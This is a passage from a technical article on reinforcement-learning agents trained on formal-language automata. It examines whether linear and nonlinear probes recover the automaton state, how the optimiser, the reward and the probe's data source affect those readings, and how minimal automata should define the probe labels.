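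The agent for ends_with_1000, which wins if the string ends in 1000, had a probe gap of 0.62 but a normalised reward of only 0.41, which is a planning gap. With optimal play, each of the last four symbols has a 0.75 chance of being right, so the best success rate is 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. Random play succeeds one time in 16, a normalised reward of 0.20. The agent won about 13% of its games, roughly twice the rate of random play.

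A readable state doesn't mean that this agent was close to solving the task and only failed to act on what it knew. The best strategy for ends_with_1000 doesn't require the state. An agent could play 1 with four steps left and 0 on each of the last three, using only the clock, but this agent hadn't learned that timing. The state is also easy to encode, since it depends on at most the last four symbols, and even an untrained recurrent network may retain those.

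Reward alone would not have separated these two cases. On nine of Allchin's tasks, the agent's reward was at least 0.25 below the optimum, and the probe gaps on those tasks ranged from 0.03 to 0.65. Across all the tasks, the rank correlation between the shortfall in reward and the probe gap was only −0.29.

### Was it the optimiser or the reward?

In the first experiments, the probe performed at chance for every architecture. Allchin had trained these agents with A2C, a simple method that makes an action more likely if the reward is higher than the agent estimated. A2C might have been too weak, or a single reward at the end of the game might be too little information for any optimiser to learn the state from.

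Before seeing any results from a stronger optimiser, Allchin wrote down both hypotheses, an experiment and a rule for deciding between them. The experiment compared A2C with PPO, which reuses each batch of games several times while limiting how far the policy can move. It also compared broadcast credit, which gives every step the full final reward, with discounted credit, which gives earlier steps less. If changing the optimiser raised the probe gap, that would support the first hypothesis. If changing the credit scheme raised it, that would support the second.

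The table gives the results for the GRU over five training runs, with 95% intervals. If the probe read the state perfectly, the gap would be about 0.46 on parity and 0.60 on mod_3.

| Optimiser and credit | Parity reward | Parity probe gap | mod_3 reward | mod_3 probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, broadcast | 0.66 ± 0.04 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 ± 0.07 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.66 ± 0.18 | 0.15 ± 0.12 |
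| PPO, broadcast | 0.79 ± 0.14 | 0.13 ± 0.09 | 0.96 ± 0.08 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 ± 0.11 | 0.20 ± 0.11 | 0.80 ± 0.18 | 0.21 ± 0.12 |

Allchin concluded that the optimiser matters more than the credit scheme and withdrew an earlier claim that sparse reward cannot teach an agent the state. The parity results support this, since PPO raised the probe gap by 0.12 and 0.18, while changing the credit scheme moved it by at most 0.07. The mod_3 results are less clear, because PPO added 0.32 with broadcast credit but only 0.06 with discounted credit, less than the 0.13 that discounting added to A2C. The intervals are also wide. PPO differs from A2C in several ways, including how it estimates the benefit of each action, so the experiment can't show which difference helped.

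PPO's best result on mod_3 was a gap of 0.34. When Allchin added a loss for predicting the true state, the gap was 0.36, so the agent had learned nearly as much about that state from reward alone as it did with the extra loss.

### Failure within a budget

A2C might also have needed more training. Allchin ran it for five times as long, with ten training runs per task. On mod_3, the normalised reward rose from 0.51 to 0.95 and the probe gap from 0.02 to 0.34. Someone who had stopped at the original training length would have reported a perception gap that more training removed. On parity, the longer runs left the reward at 0.67, the level of random play, and the probe gap at 0.02.

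Parity was possible to learn from these games, since PPO made some progress on it with the original budget. Changing the reward also helped. When Allchin added a reward at each step for the change in the best achievable score, the probe gap reached 0.30 on parity and 0.35 on mod_3.

A perception gap is therefore specific to the optimiser, reward and budget used. This training did not produce a state that the probe could recover, but the capacity test shows that other training could. It is unknown whether ten times the budget would have been enough for A2C on parity.

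There is a theoretical reason to expect long periods with no visible progress. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed a small transformer that must apply a series of *L* operations to a state, writing down each intermediate state. The transformer can already apply one operation, and is rewarded only if the final state is correct. They proved that, with *d* possible states, the success rate beyond a critical length starts at about 1/*d*, and the gradient is at most of the order of *d* raised to a negative power proportional to *L*, so the training signal shrinks exponentially with length. Supervised training on every intermediate state avoids this problem and works well beyond the critical length.

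Huang and colleagues also studied training on a mixture of short and long problems. Progress on short problems eventually makes longer ones learnable. But if the lengths are far apart, the reward on the next length stays near zero for a long time, then rises quickly to a near-perfect level. During the flat period, a run that is about to succeed can have the same near-zero reward as one that never will.

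The theorems do not directly cover Allchin's experiments. They concern a class of groups that excludes parity and the counters, and a one-layer transformer that can write down its state, whereas the GRU has to hold it in memory. But they show that a network can fail for a long time on a state-tracking task for reasons unrelated to its capacity.

### A test on 153 new automata

In Allchin's original 15 tasks, the hard ones were mostly permutation automata, in which no symbol merges two states. To test whether this pattern held more generally, Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and two or three symbols. In 103 of them, every symbol was a random permutation of the states. The other 50 had random transitions that could merge states. Allchin kept an automaton only if the best achievable score was below 0.98 and beat random play by more than 0.08. The GRU passed the capacity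 test on these automata, and Allchin trained five agents on each with PPO.

| Type of automaton | Number | Perception gap | Planning gap | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Non-permutation | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

Permutation structure predicted a perception gap with a precision of 0.83 (86/103, 95% interval 0.75 to 0.89) and a recall of 0.81 (86/106). The odds of a perception gap were 7.6 times as high for permutation automata as for the others (p < 10⁻⁶).

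The precision is less impressive than it looks, because perception gaps were so common that flagging every automaton would have had a precision of 106/153, or 0.69. The sample was also far from typical, since about half of it came from automata that Allchin expected to be hard, which make up only about 1% of random automata that pass the filter. The odds ratio and the separate rates of 83% and 40% are more informative than the overall precision and recall, although they too depend on how Allchin generated the automata.

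The verdict uses the average recovery over five training runs, which can hide large differences between them. If two runs recovered the state perfectly and three recovered nothing, the average would be 0.4 and the automaton would count as a perception gap. The label therefore means that training did not reliably produce the state. Precision stayed between 0.75 and 0.87 when the threshold was moved from 0.5 to values between 0.3 and 0.7. The result also held with a nonlinear probe and with probe data from random play.

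A second predictor did much worse. Allchin had measured each task's control leverage, meaning how much of the benefit of full control the agent keeps when it controls only some of the steps:

leverage = (V_opt − V_random) / (V_full − V_random)

For parity, this is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Leverage and permutation structure together had perfectly separated the hard and easy tasks in the original set of 15. Among the new permutation automata, 38 should have been easy according to their leverage, but 30 of these had perception gaps. Part of the original predictor had evidently overfitted to the first 15 tasks.

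Agents with a perception gap usually played badly too. Their median normalised reward was 0.48, and only two of the 106 automata had a reward of at least 0.85. An agent can therefore earn a high reward by a shortcut, with no sign of the state in its activations, but this was rare in these tests.

The 20 perception gaps in non-permutation automata remain unexplained. Allchin tried several structural properties, such as how quickly random symbols mix the states, but none separated these automata from the ones that agents learned.

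### Why early actions may receive no credit

Allchin's proposed explanation starts with how these agents learn from reward. After each game, the training method multiplies the final reward by the score of each action, the direction in weight space that would make the action more likely. With broadcast credit, the expected contribution of step *t* is

E[*R* ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ)]

where *R* is the reward, π is the policy and *h*ₜ is everything the agent has observed so far. If the reward is equally likely after every action, these adjustments cancel out on average, and the agent learns nothing from that step.

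This happens in the parity game when the agent picks the first symbol and the environment draws a later one at random. The random symbol is equally likely to flip the parity or leave it alone, so the game ends in an even state half the time whatever the agent picks. The first symbol still affects the final state, but the reward carries no information about whether that symbol was a good choice.

For permutation automata in general, Allchin proves that the expected contribution of a controlled step with *s* steps after it is at most

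*B* √*n* (*c* + (1 − *c*)σ)ˢ

Here *B* is a bound on the size of the score, *n* is the number of states, and σ is the factor by which one random symbol shrinks differences in value between states. The agent's later actions can rearrange or average these values but cannot enlarge the differences between them. Each random symbol shrinks the differences, so the bound falls exponentially with the number of random symbols.

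For parity, σ is 0, so the last factor reduces to *c*ˢ, the probability that the agent controls every later step. With *c* = 0.5 and ten steps to go, it is 1/1,024. For mod_5, σ is about 0.81, and the factor is 0.37 for the same *c* and number of steps.

A merging automaton may avoid the problem in two ways. If it forgets old symbols, as ends_with_1000 does, early actions don't matter and the agent only has to learn the late ones. If it has an accepting state that it never leaves, an early action that reaches this state still determines the reward at the end. Allchin calculated how much the state at one step affects the chance of winning after a series of random symbols. For parity, the effect vanished after one symbol, and for the counters it shrank roughly geometrically. In a task modelled on a software workflow, where the agent has to reach a final state and stay there, the effect did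 not shrink.

This suggests that delay itself is not the problem. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from a different model, in which an agent chooses a sequence of movements and receives most of its reward for ending near a target. Learning time grew exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, because random movements rarely end near the target, but it did not depend on the number of steps. Late reward only added a phase in which the agent straightened its path. In this model, an early movement shifts the endpoint as much as a late one, and no later event erases its effect. In the parity game, random play wins half the time, so reward is frequent, but later randomness removes the connection between early actions and reward.

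The proof assumes that the agent's later choices do not respond to the action at step *t* or to any symbol after it. This is true of an agent that ignores its input, but it may not be true of a trained agent. If the agent pays attention to its input, the bound may not hold. In the parity game, for example, the agent could remember a random symbol and play the same one later, which would cancel the effect on parity. Allchin presents the result as a possible explanation of why learning is slow to start, not as a proof that learning is impossible.

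The argument also explains little about the last step, where the reward does depend on the agent's choice. An agent that controls this step in effect receives one label for the parity of the whole preceding string. This is a hard way to learn parity, as the previous section explained. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a widely held belief that neural networks need exponentially many examples or training steps to learn the parity of random bits, although they can learn it efficiently if the data include the intermediate computations. The GRU may therefore fail on parity because early actions get almost no credit and the useful signal from the last action is hard to learn from. Shorter games reduce both problems, which may explain PPO's partial progress.

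The bound also does not explain every difference between tasks. It falls more slowly for larger counters, yet these were harder to learn. As *k* rose from 3 to 11, PPO's probe gap fell from 99% to 31% of what the same network reached with an extra loss for predicting the true state. In the non-permutation automata with perception gaps, early states generally still affected the reward, so vanishing credit does not explain most of those failures.

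### Remedies for a hard counter

If credit is the bottleneck, changing the task so that the agent gets better information should help. Allchin tried this on mod_5, first by adding a hold symbol, which leaves the state unchanged. Once the agent reaches remainder 0, it can hold that state on the steps it controls. The automaton is still a permutation automaton, because holding does not merge any states.

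The second change gave the agent an extra observation at each step, a symbol that identified the current state with probability *β* and was random noise otherwise. At *β* = 0.1, with five possible symbols, it matched the true state 28% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Most of the agents also trained to predict the symbol before seeing it, which requires no labels from the experimenter.

| Version of mod_5 | Training runs | Normalised reward | Probe gap |
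|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.50 ± 0.22 | 0.17 ± 0.16 |
| With hold | 3 | 0.89 ± 0.09 | 0.27 ± 0.04 |
| Noise only (*β* = 0), with prediction | 3 | 0.50 ± 0.24 | 0.14 ± 0.16 |
| *β* = 0.1, without prediction | 5 | 0.90 ± 0.07 | 0.38 ± 0.02 |
| *β* = 0.1, with prediction | 5 | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 0.47 ± 0.02 |

The ± values are standard deviations across runs. Training on the true state gives a probe gap of about 0.47, and the last version reaches that level. The informative observations accounted for most of the improvement. Adding the prediction task made a larger difference on games of 65 to 128 steps, where it raised the normalised reward from 0.61 to 0.80.

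The original version of mod_5 may have scored low by chance in this experiment. In another set of five runs with the same method, its normalised reward averaged 0.72 and its probe gap 0.24. Compared with those runs, the hold still improved the reward but barely changed the probe gap. The evidence that the informative observations increased the probe gap is stronger, because their gap of 0.47 is well above both baselines.

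These remedies show that the GRU can learn to encode the state during reinforcement learning, as well as from labels alone, but not that it can learn the original task. In the version with extra observations, the agent no longer has to discover the state from reward, because even a noisy hint at each step gives it feedback far more often than one reward per game.

### A language model that starts with the state

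The GRUs start with random weights, but a language model has already learned a lot before reinforcement learning begins. Allchin tested this case with Qwen2.5 models, using the text version of the tasks in which the model answers without written reasoning. In eight-step games, probes could read part of the state before the model had any training on the task. On parity, a linear probe of the frozen 3-billion-parameter model had a balanced accuracy of 0.75, where chance is 0.50. At 24 steps, however, the probe for mod_5 was close to chance.

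Reinforcement learning then made little use of this information. Allchin trained the 3-billion-parameter model on eight-step games of mod_5 with PPO, for 300 updates and three runs. The reward showed no upward trend, and the state stayed about as readable as at the start. The same method did improve the model's reward on the workflow task, so the optimiser was working.

For mod_7, Allchin raised the agent's control to *c* = 0.8 and calculated how well an agent could do if it remembered only the last few symbols. Random play has a normalised reward of 0.18. The best agent with a one-symbol memory reaches 0.71, and the best with a four-symbol memory reaches 0.96. All six runs spent time on a plateau between 0.47 and 0.68, below the best one-symbol agent. Five of them then climbed to peaks between 0.95 and 1.05, where values above 1 reflect sampling error. Four of those five later collapsed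 to 0.13, below random play, and the fifth fell back to the plateau.

Allchin saved copies of the model during three of these runs and probed them at the last token before the model chose a symbol. The table shows some of the results. Chance performance for the probe is between 0.14 and 0.20.

| Model | Normalised reward | Balanced accuracy of linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, before training | 0.21 | 0.87 |
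| First run, at its peak | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| First run, 15 updates later | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Second run, after collapse | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Third run, after collapse | 0.06 | 0.54 |

The collapsed models played worse than random, although probes could still read much of the state. In the third run, the state was even easier to read at the last token of the game's history, where the linear probe scored 0.81. The first run kept a high reward while its probe score fell by more than half. It was therefore impossible to tell from the probe scores alone which models were playing well.

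The frozen model is the most important comparison. Its state was highly readable before any reinforcement learning, but its reward was close to random, so it would have counted as a planning gap. Because reinforcement learning had not made the state readable, Allchin argues that probes of a pretrained agent should be compared with the frozen model instead of with chance. None of the language-model runs combined a high reward with an unreadable state, but this is weak evidence about larger models because the runs covered only a few short tasks.

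### Have others found the same?

No independent replication of Allchin's experiments seems to have appeared by December 2026. Allchin repeated the test on the first 33 of the new automata with an LSTM, and 22 of the GRU's 24 perception gaps appeared again. The result is therefore probably not specific to the GRU, but the repeat used the same tasks, code and training method.

The most closely related experiment was more encouraging. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) trains agents on tasks defined by formal rules, using one network to act and another, the predictor, to process the history. A linear classifier recovered the automaton's state from the predictor's activations with 99.6% accuracy in two tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. In a grid world whose task required equal numbers of two symbols in order, accuracy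 was 94.1% but varied considerably between runs. These results don't contradict Allchin's perception gaps, because the architecture and tasks differ. They are closer to the result for mod_5, where training a network to predict its observations helped it encode the state.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, give better evidence that an agent can encode the state and still choose badly. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model, move through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, and probed its activations for the state of the game over 3,194 decisions. Before the model began to reason, the probes were 100% accurate on whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They identified its exact position only 34.8% of the time, but were within one square 95.5% of the time.

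Okcu and colleagues compared these beliefs with the model's actions by inferring from its past choices how much it valued each state. The belief-action gap is the value the model lost by not choosing the best action, given the beliefs the probes decoded. The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. For decisions where every probe was correct, the averages were 0.514 and 0.288, so wrong beliefs were not the main cause. Reasoning brought the model's actions closer to its beliefs even though it made the state harder to decode, and probe accuracy for the exact position fell to 13.1%.

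This parallels the planning gap in a very different agent, but the measurement is less direct than Allchin's. The prompt showed the whole grid and stated whether the model had the key, so a probe could succeed without the model having tracked anything. The inferred values were also a rough guide to the model's preferences. They predicted only 45.2% of its actions after reasoning, with four actions to choose from, so some of the measured gap may reflect errors in those values rather than poor decisions.

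## Does it matter whose behaviour supplies the probe's data?

The conclusions in the previous section came from probes trained on games the agents played themselves. Those games overrepresent the states an agent favours. This skew can raise or lower a probe's score even though the network's weights stay the same.

### How an agent's habits change the score

Suppose an automaton has two states, A and B. The agent keeps the automaton in A for 90% of the steps, while random play visits both states equally often. A probe correctly identifies A 98% of the time and B 60% of the time on data from either source. The table shows its results on 1,000 positions from each source.

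| | On-policy data | Random play |
|---|---|---|
| Positions in A and B | 900 and 100 | 500 and 500 |
| Correct in A and B | 882 and 60 | 490 and 300 |
| Accuracy | 0.942 | 0.790 |
| Majority baseline | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| Recovery | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Raw accuracy is much higher on the agent's own data, but always answering A would score 0.90 there. Recovery is lower on that data. Compared with always answering A, the probe gains 60 correct answers in state B but loses 18 in state A, for a net gain of 42 out of a possible 100. Under random play, it gains 300 and loses only 10, for a net gain of 290 out of a possible 500. With Allchin's threshold of 0.5, the same network would have a perception gap on one dataset and not on the other. Balanced accuracy is the same for both because it gives each state equal weight.

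Balanced accuracy corrects only for how often each state occurs. An agent's behaviour can also make the state easier to guess, which makes a weak representation look good by every measure. Suppose an agent in the parity game controls 80% of the steps and always plays 0. The environment chooses the other symbols at random, so each symbol is a 1 with probability 0.1. If the network stores only the latest symbol, a probe can still predict "odd" after a 1 and "even" after a 0. After two symbols, this prediction is right whenever the first symbol was a 0, which is 90% of the time. The majority baseline is 0.82, so recovery is 0.08/0.18 = 0.44, and balanced accuracy is 0.74. Under random play, the first symbol is a 1 half the time, and the probe's accuracy falls to chance. The network never tracked parity, but the latest symbol was a good substitute because the agent always played 0. An off-policy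 read-out of the frozen network can reveal this.

### Four read-outs of the same networks

Allchin applied a linear probe and an MLP with one hidden layer to five frozen, trained networks for each of the 153 new automata, first on the agent's own games (on-policy) and then on random play (off-policy). The table counts the automata with a perception gap. As before, precision is the share of permutation automata that have a gap, and recall is the share of gaps that occur in permutation automata.

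| | Linear, on-policy | MLP, on-policy | Linear, random play | MLP, random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception gaps | 106 | 103 | 112 | 109 |
| Original gaps that remain | 106 | 103 | 102 | 100 |
| Precision | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Recall | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The classification barely depends on whether the probe is linear or an MLP. On the agents' own games, using an MLP removes only three gaps, so nonlinear encoding explains few of the linear probe's failures. Switching the linear probe's data to random play removes four of the original gaps and adds ten. Allchin attributes the ten new gaps to visitation skew, which had made the on-policy probes look better than they were.

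Random play also separates the two kinds of automaton more clearly. With the linear probe, the number of permutation automata with a gap rises from 86 to 93, while the number among the other 50 automata falls from 20 to 19. The odds ratio therefore doubles, from 7.6 to about 15. Higher precision alone would not show this separation, because extra gaps tend to raise precision even if they are spread evenly across both kinds.

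The agents' own games already covered at least 93% of the states on average, so random play added few new ones. It mainly changed how often each state occurred and which symbols led to it.

The score can change a lot without changing the verdict. On mod_5, recovery fell from 0.48 on the agents' own games to 0.26 on random play. Both values are below the threshold, but almost half of what the on-policy probe recovered depended on the agents' behaviour. The EAN barcode agent stayed at chance with all four read-outs, and the state stayed fully readable in the tasks with planning gaps.

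The threshold of 0.5 is a convention, so Allchin also varied it. These are the results for the linear probe.

| Recovery threshold | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps, on-policy | 86 | 99 | 106 | 112 | 116 |
| Gaps, random play | 96 | 104 | 112 | 120 | 125 |
| Precision, on-policy | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Precision, random play | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
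| Recall, on-policy | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Recall, random play | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 adds about 30 perception gaps with either source of data, while switching to random play adds between five and ten at each threshold. The number of gaps therefore depends more on the threshold than on whose games supply the data. Random play gives higher precision at every threshold and higher recall at every threshold except 0.6.

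### Earlier comparisons in Atari and Othello

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) had already compared random and skilled play in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, using a benchmark they built from 22 video games. They took the true values of variables such as the player's position and the score from the console's memory, and trained linear probes to predict them from a network's activations. The frames came either from agents that acted at random or from PPO-trained agents that still took a random action 20% of the time. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect probe. ST-DIM trains a network without labels by having it recognise which frames follow each other.

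| Network | Random agents' games | PPO agents' games |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the most frequent value) | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Untrained | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| ST-DIM | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Trained on the true values | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The ranking is the same in both columns. The benchmark does not separate the networks' training data from the probes' data, so ST-DIM's lower score on the PPO agents' games could come from either. The untrained network learned nothing from any game, so its score isolates the effect of the probe's data, and it also falls by 0.06.

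Scores in individual games changed more than these averages did, in both directions. ST-DIM's score fell from 0.88 to 0.66 in Breakout and rose from 0.60 to 0.74 in Pitfall. Some of these changes may reflect which variables were scored, because Anand and colleagues dropped any that nearly always had the same value, and a variable can be almost constant under one way of playing but not another.

Anand and colleagues also probed the PPO agents' own networks on the PPO agents' games. The average F1 was 0.27, compared with 0.38 for the untrained network, and the trained network did better in only one game, Tennis. They call this result preliminary. The probes used only the agents' own games, so we can't tell whether random play would have given the trained networks a better or worse score.

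In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. One network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games. Nonlinear probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer, their error was 1.7% for the network trained on random games and 9.4% for the one trained on championship games, compared with 25.4% for an untrained network. But there were almost 180 times as many random games, so the comparison does not show that randomness made the difference.

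*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested such networks without probes by checking whether openings that lead to the same board also lead to the same predicted moves. The network trained on championship games failed on most pairs, while the one trained on random games did well. When the experiment forced moves the networks would not have chosen, the network trained on random games still played almost perfectly, but the other failed immediately. A probe can therefore decode much of the board from a network that fails in unfamiliar games.

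### When random play is the wrong test

Random play can also make a good representation look bad, because it can put a frozen network in situations that rarely or never arise in the network's own games. For example, an agent that plays the version of mod_5 with a hold symbol might reach remainder 0 and then hold it whenever it has control. Random play produces long strings with far fewer holds, and if the network fails to track the remainder on them, the probe scores badly.

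Small changes to a game can make a trained agent perform much worse. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested an agent trained on Amidar, a video game in which the player earns points by travelling along the lines of a grid. When they filled in one line segment before the start, the agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude. No sequence of actions could have produced this starting position, so it is a harsher test than random play. The experiment also measures the agent's decisions rather than what a probe can read.

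The danger is smaller in Allchin's games because the environment draws half the symbols at random while the agents train. The danger grows as agents control more of what happens to them.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, checked whether the source of the behaviour affected their results for networks that predict how an environment responds to actions. They used 1,000 episodes of random movement per environment, then repeated the tests on episodes steered by each model's own controller. Their main score measures how well a model predicts its own later activations. In all but one case, it was no higher on the model's own episodes. The exception was LeWM, a model that learned from images, on a task with a two-jointed arm. Its score collapsed within a few steps of random movement but levelled off near 0.7 on its own episodes. Unfamiliar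 data don't obviously explain this difference, because half of LeWM's training episodes came from the same kind of random movement. The conclusions from probes also held on both kinds of data, with velocity harder to read from models trained on images than from models that received the true state.

Random play is unsuitable when the labels depend on the agent's own behaviour, because the labels would no longer describe the agent if someone else chose the moves. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) probes for concepts of this kind in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Its probes use data from the agent's own games, with a new dataset for each stage of training.

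A researcher needs on-policy data to show what a network represents while its agent acts, and off-policy data as well to show that the network tracks the state after any string. If an agent influences what it observes and the label does not depend on who is playing, reporting both read-outs makes sense, each with its majority baseline and balanced accuracy. If only the off-policy score is high, unequal state frequencies may have lowered the on-policy score, as in the example with states A and B. If both scores are low, unequal state frequencies are probably not the reason.

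A score that is high only on-policy is harder to interpret. The agent's habits may have made the answer predictable, or random play may have put the network in situations too unlike its usual games. Data between the two extremes can help, and Witty and colleagues describe a way to collect it by having the agent play normally for a while and then take *k* random actions. Increasing *k* from zero would show whether the probe's score falls after a small departure from normal play or only after a large one.

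Off-policy sequences can be chosen deliberately instead of at random. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), an adversary picks valid chess sequences meant to make a network break the rules. This is a good way to find failures, but it reveals little about how often they occur in ordinary play.

### Splitting by episode and testing at new lengths

Whichever data the probe uses, the test set has to consist of whole episodes, because neighbouring positions are near-duplicates. If a researcher randomly assigns 70% of positions to training, a test position in the middle of an episode has at least one immediate neighbour in the training set 91% of the time (1 − 0.3²). When the state changes slowly, a flexible probe can score well by memorising the label for each stretch of an episode.

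Li and colleagues split their Othello data by position rather than by game, so their error rates may be somewhat too low. This is unlikely to explain their main result, because the probes of the untrained network had the same advantage and still made far more errors.

Allchin generated 60 to 150 new episodes at each of three lengths (16, 32 and 64 steps) and used 70% of them for training. With 60 episodes per length, there are 6,720 positions but only 180 episodes, 54 of them in the test set. Positions within an episode are not independent, so the number of test episodes is a better guide to the uncertainty than the number of test positions, which is roughly 2,000.

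Long episodes also count for more if every position has equal weight. *MotionMEM* (2026), which probes a network that controls robots, avoids this by calculating accuracy for each episode and then averaging. It also uses only training episodes to choose how strongly to penalise large probe weights. Choosing such settings on the test episodes would inflate the score.

Splitting by episode doesn't remove every duplicate. Only 16 four-symbol binary strings exist, so with 105 random training episodes, the first four symbols of a test episode almost certainly also begin a training episode. An agent with fixed habits repeats itself even more. Anand and colleagues removed duplicates between their training and test sets, and the Sokoban study tested its probes on separate levels.

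The effect of game length needs a separate test. Allchin's agents trained on games of at most 32 steps, but the probe data include games of 64. Across the three game lengths, 29% of the positions come after step 32. A low pooled score could mean that the network never learned the state, or that it learned the state but fails to track it in longer games. Reporting the score by position separates these cases.

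A researcher can also train the probe on short games and test it on long ones. If the probe still works, the network keeps the state in the same form beyond its training length. If it fails but a new probe trained on long games succeeds, the state is still readable but encoded differently.

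## What should a probe of a formal language predict?

Formal languages suit probing because a program can compute the true state after every prefix (the part of the string read so far). But that state depends on which machine the program runs, and many machines recognise the same language.

For example, the usual parity machine has two states. Another machine counts the 1s modulo 4 and accepts when the count is 0 or 2. Both accept exactly the strings with an even number of 1s. But after reading 0110, the first machine is back in its starting state, while the second is in state 2. The two machines therefore give a probe different labels for the same language.

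### Equivalent prefixes and minimal machines

Two prefixes *s* and *t* are equivalent for a language *L* if no continuation tells them apart. That is, for every string *e*, including the empty one:

*se* is in *L* exactly when *te* is in *L*

Two states of an automaton are equivalent if the same continuations lead from both to acceptance. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, no two states of a language's smallest automaton are equivalent. This minimal automaton is unique apart from the names of its states, and each state corresponds to one class of equivalent prefixes. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* uses the theorem to design its tests.

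To minimise an automaton by hand, you first remove any states that no string can reach. You then put the accepting states in one group and the rest in another, and split a group whenever the same symbol takes its members to different groups.

The following machine reads a binary number from left to right and accepts it if it is divisible by 6. As in Allchin's counters, each bit *b* changes the remainder *r* to 2*r* + *b*, here reduced modulo 6.

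| Remainder | After reading 0 | After reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accepting) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |

1. The first two groups are {0} and {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}.
2. Reading a 0 takes remainder 3 to the accepting state but the others in its group to non-accepting states. The groups become {0}, {3} and {1, 2, 4, 5}.
3. Reading a 1 takes remainders 1 and 4 to 3, but takes 2 and 5 to 5. The groups become {0}, {3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}.
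4. Remainders 1 and 4 have identical rows in the table, and so do 2 and 5, so no further split is possible.

The minimal machine has four states. The strings 1 and 100, which stand for 1 and 4, are equivalent. For instance, appending 10 to each gives 110 and 10010, the binary forms of 6 and 18, which are both divisible by 6. The minimal machine keeps the remainder modulo 3 and separates odd numbers from even ones only when that remainder is 0.

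### The cost of unnecessary distinctions

Suppose a network stores exactly the state of this four-state machine, and a researcher probes it for all six remainders. On long random strings, the remainders are equally common, so the majority baseline is 1/6. The probe always recognises 0 and 3 but has to guess between 1 and 4 and between 2 and 5. Its accuracy is 4/6 and its recovery is only 0.60, although the network stores everything the task requires. A probe of a real network would probably do better, because the last bit separates 1 from 4 and is usually still readable.

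The penalty is larger for the machine that counts 1s modulo 4. If a network stores only parity, the probe is right half the time against a baseline of 0.25, which gives a recovery of 0.33. Under Allchin's threshold of 0.5, this network would be classified as having a perception gap even though it tracks parity perfectly. The supervised capacity test would not reveal the mistake, because a GRU trained on the same four labels would probably learn them, which would seem to confirm that reward training had failed.

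### Did this affect Allchin's perception gaps?

Allchin did not minimise the 153 random automata before training agents on them, and 33 were not minimal. Of these, 26 had unreachable states, which do not affect the probes because they never occur in a game. Ten automata, including three of those 26, had equivalent reachable states, and only these ten could have lowered a probe's score in the way just described.

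An agent may also be able to ignore some distinctions that matter to the language. Suppose that in each of two states, symbol *a* wins permanently. In the first, *b* loses permanently and *c* leaves the game open, while in the second, *b* and *c* are swapped. The states are not equivalent, since *b* loses permanently in only one of them. But the agent should play *a* in both, and its chance of winning is the same.

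Allchin therefore merged states if they had the same optimal value and the same optimal actions for every possible number of remaining steps. This rule merges all equivalent states and some others, and it reduced the number of states in 28 automata. When the agents were scored again with the merged states, the same 106 automata had perception gaps, so precision and recall did not change.

The check makes it unlikely that redundant states produced the perception gaps, but it does not identify the least information an agent needs. Allchin's rule can separate two states even when the same action is optimal in both. In ends_with_1000, for example, an agent with three steps left can still win if the last symbol was 1, and must then play 0. If the last symbol was 0, it can no longer win, so both actions are equally good. The rule treats these as different states, although playing 0 is optimal in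 both. An agent could therefore play this game perfectly using only the number of steps left and still score badly on a probe for the merged states.

Few of the gaps are likely to have this explanation, because agents with a perception gap rarely played well.

### Labels that merge too much

Labels can also be too coarse. If the label is the set of symbols that may come next, different states can have the same label. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. The state is the number of disks in each column, and all seven moves are legal in every state where no column is full.

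With 1,000 rows, a model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts a valid move in more than 99% of states, even though it stores nothing about the board. A probe for the set of legal moves would also be very accurate on almost any network, because nearly every board has the same label. Telling two boards apart may require looking many moves ahead. *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (2026) shows that in a random automaton, by contrast, a continuation of logarithmic length is typically enough to separate any two inequivalent states that the automaton keeps revisiting.

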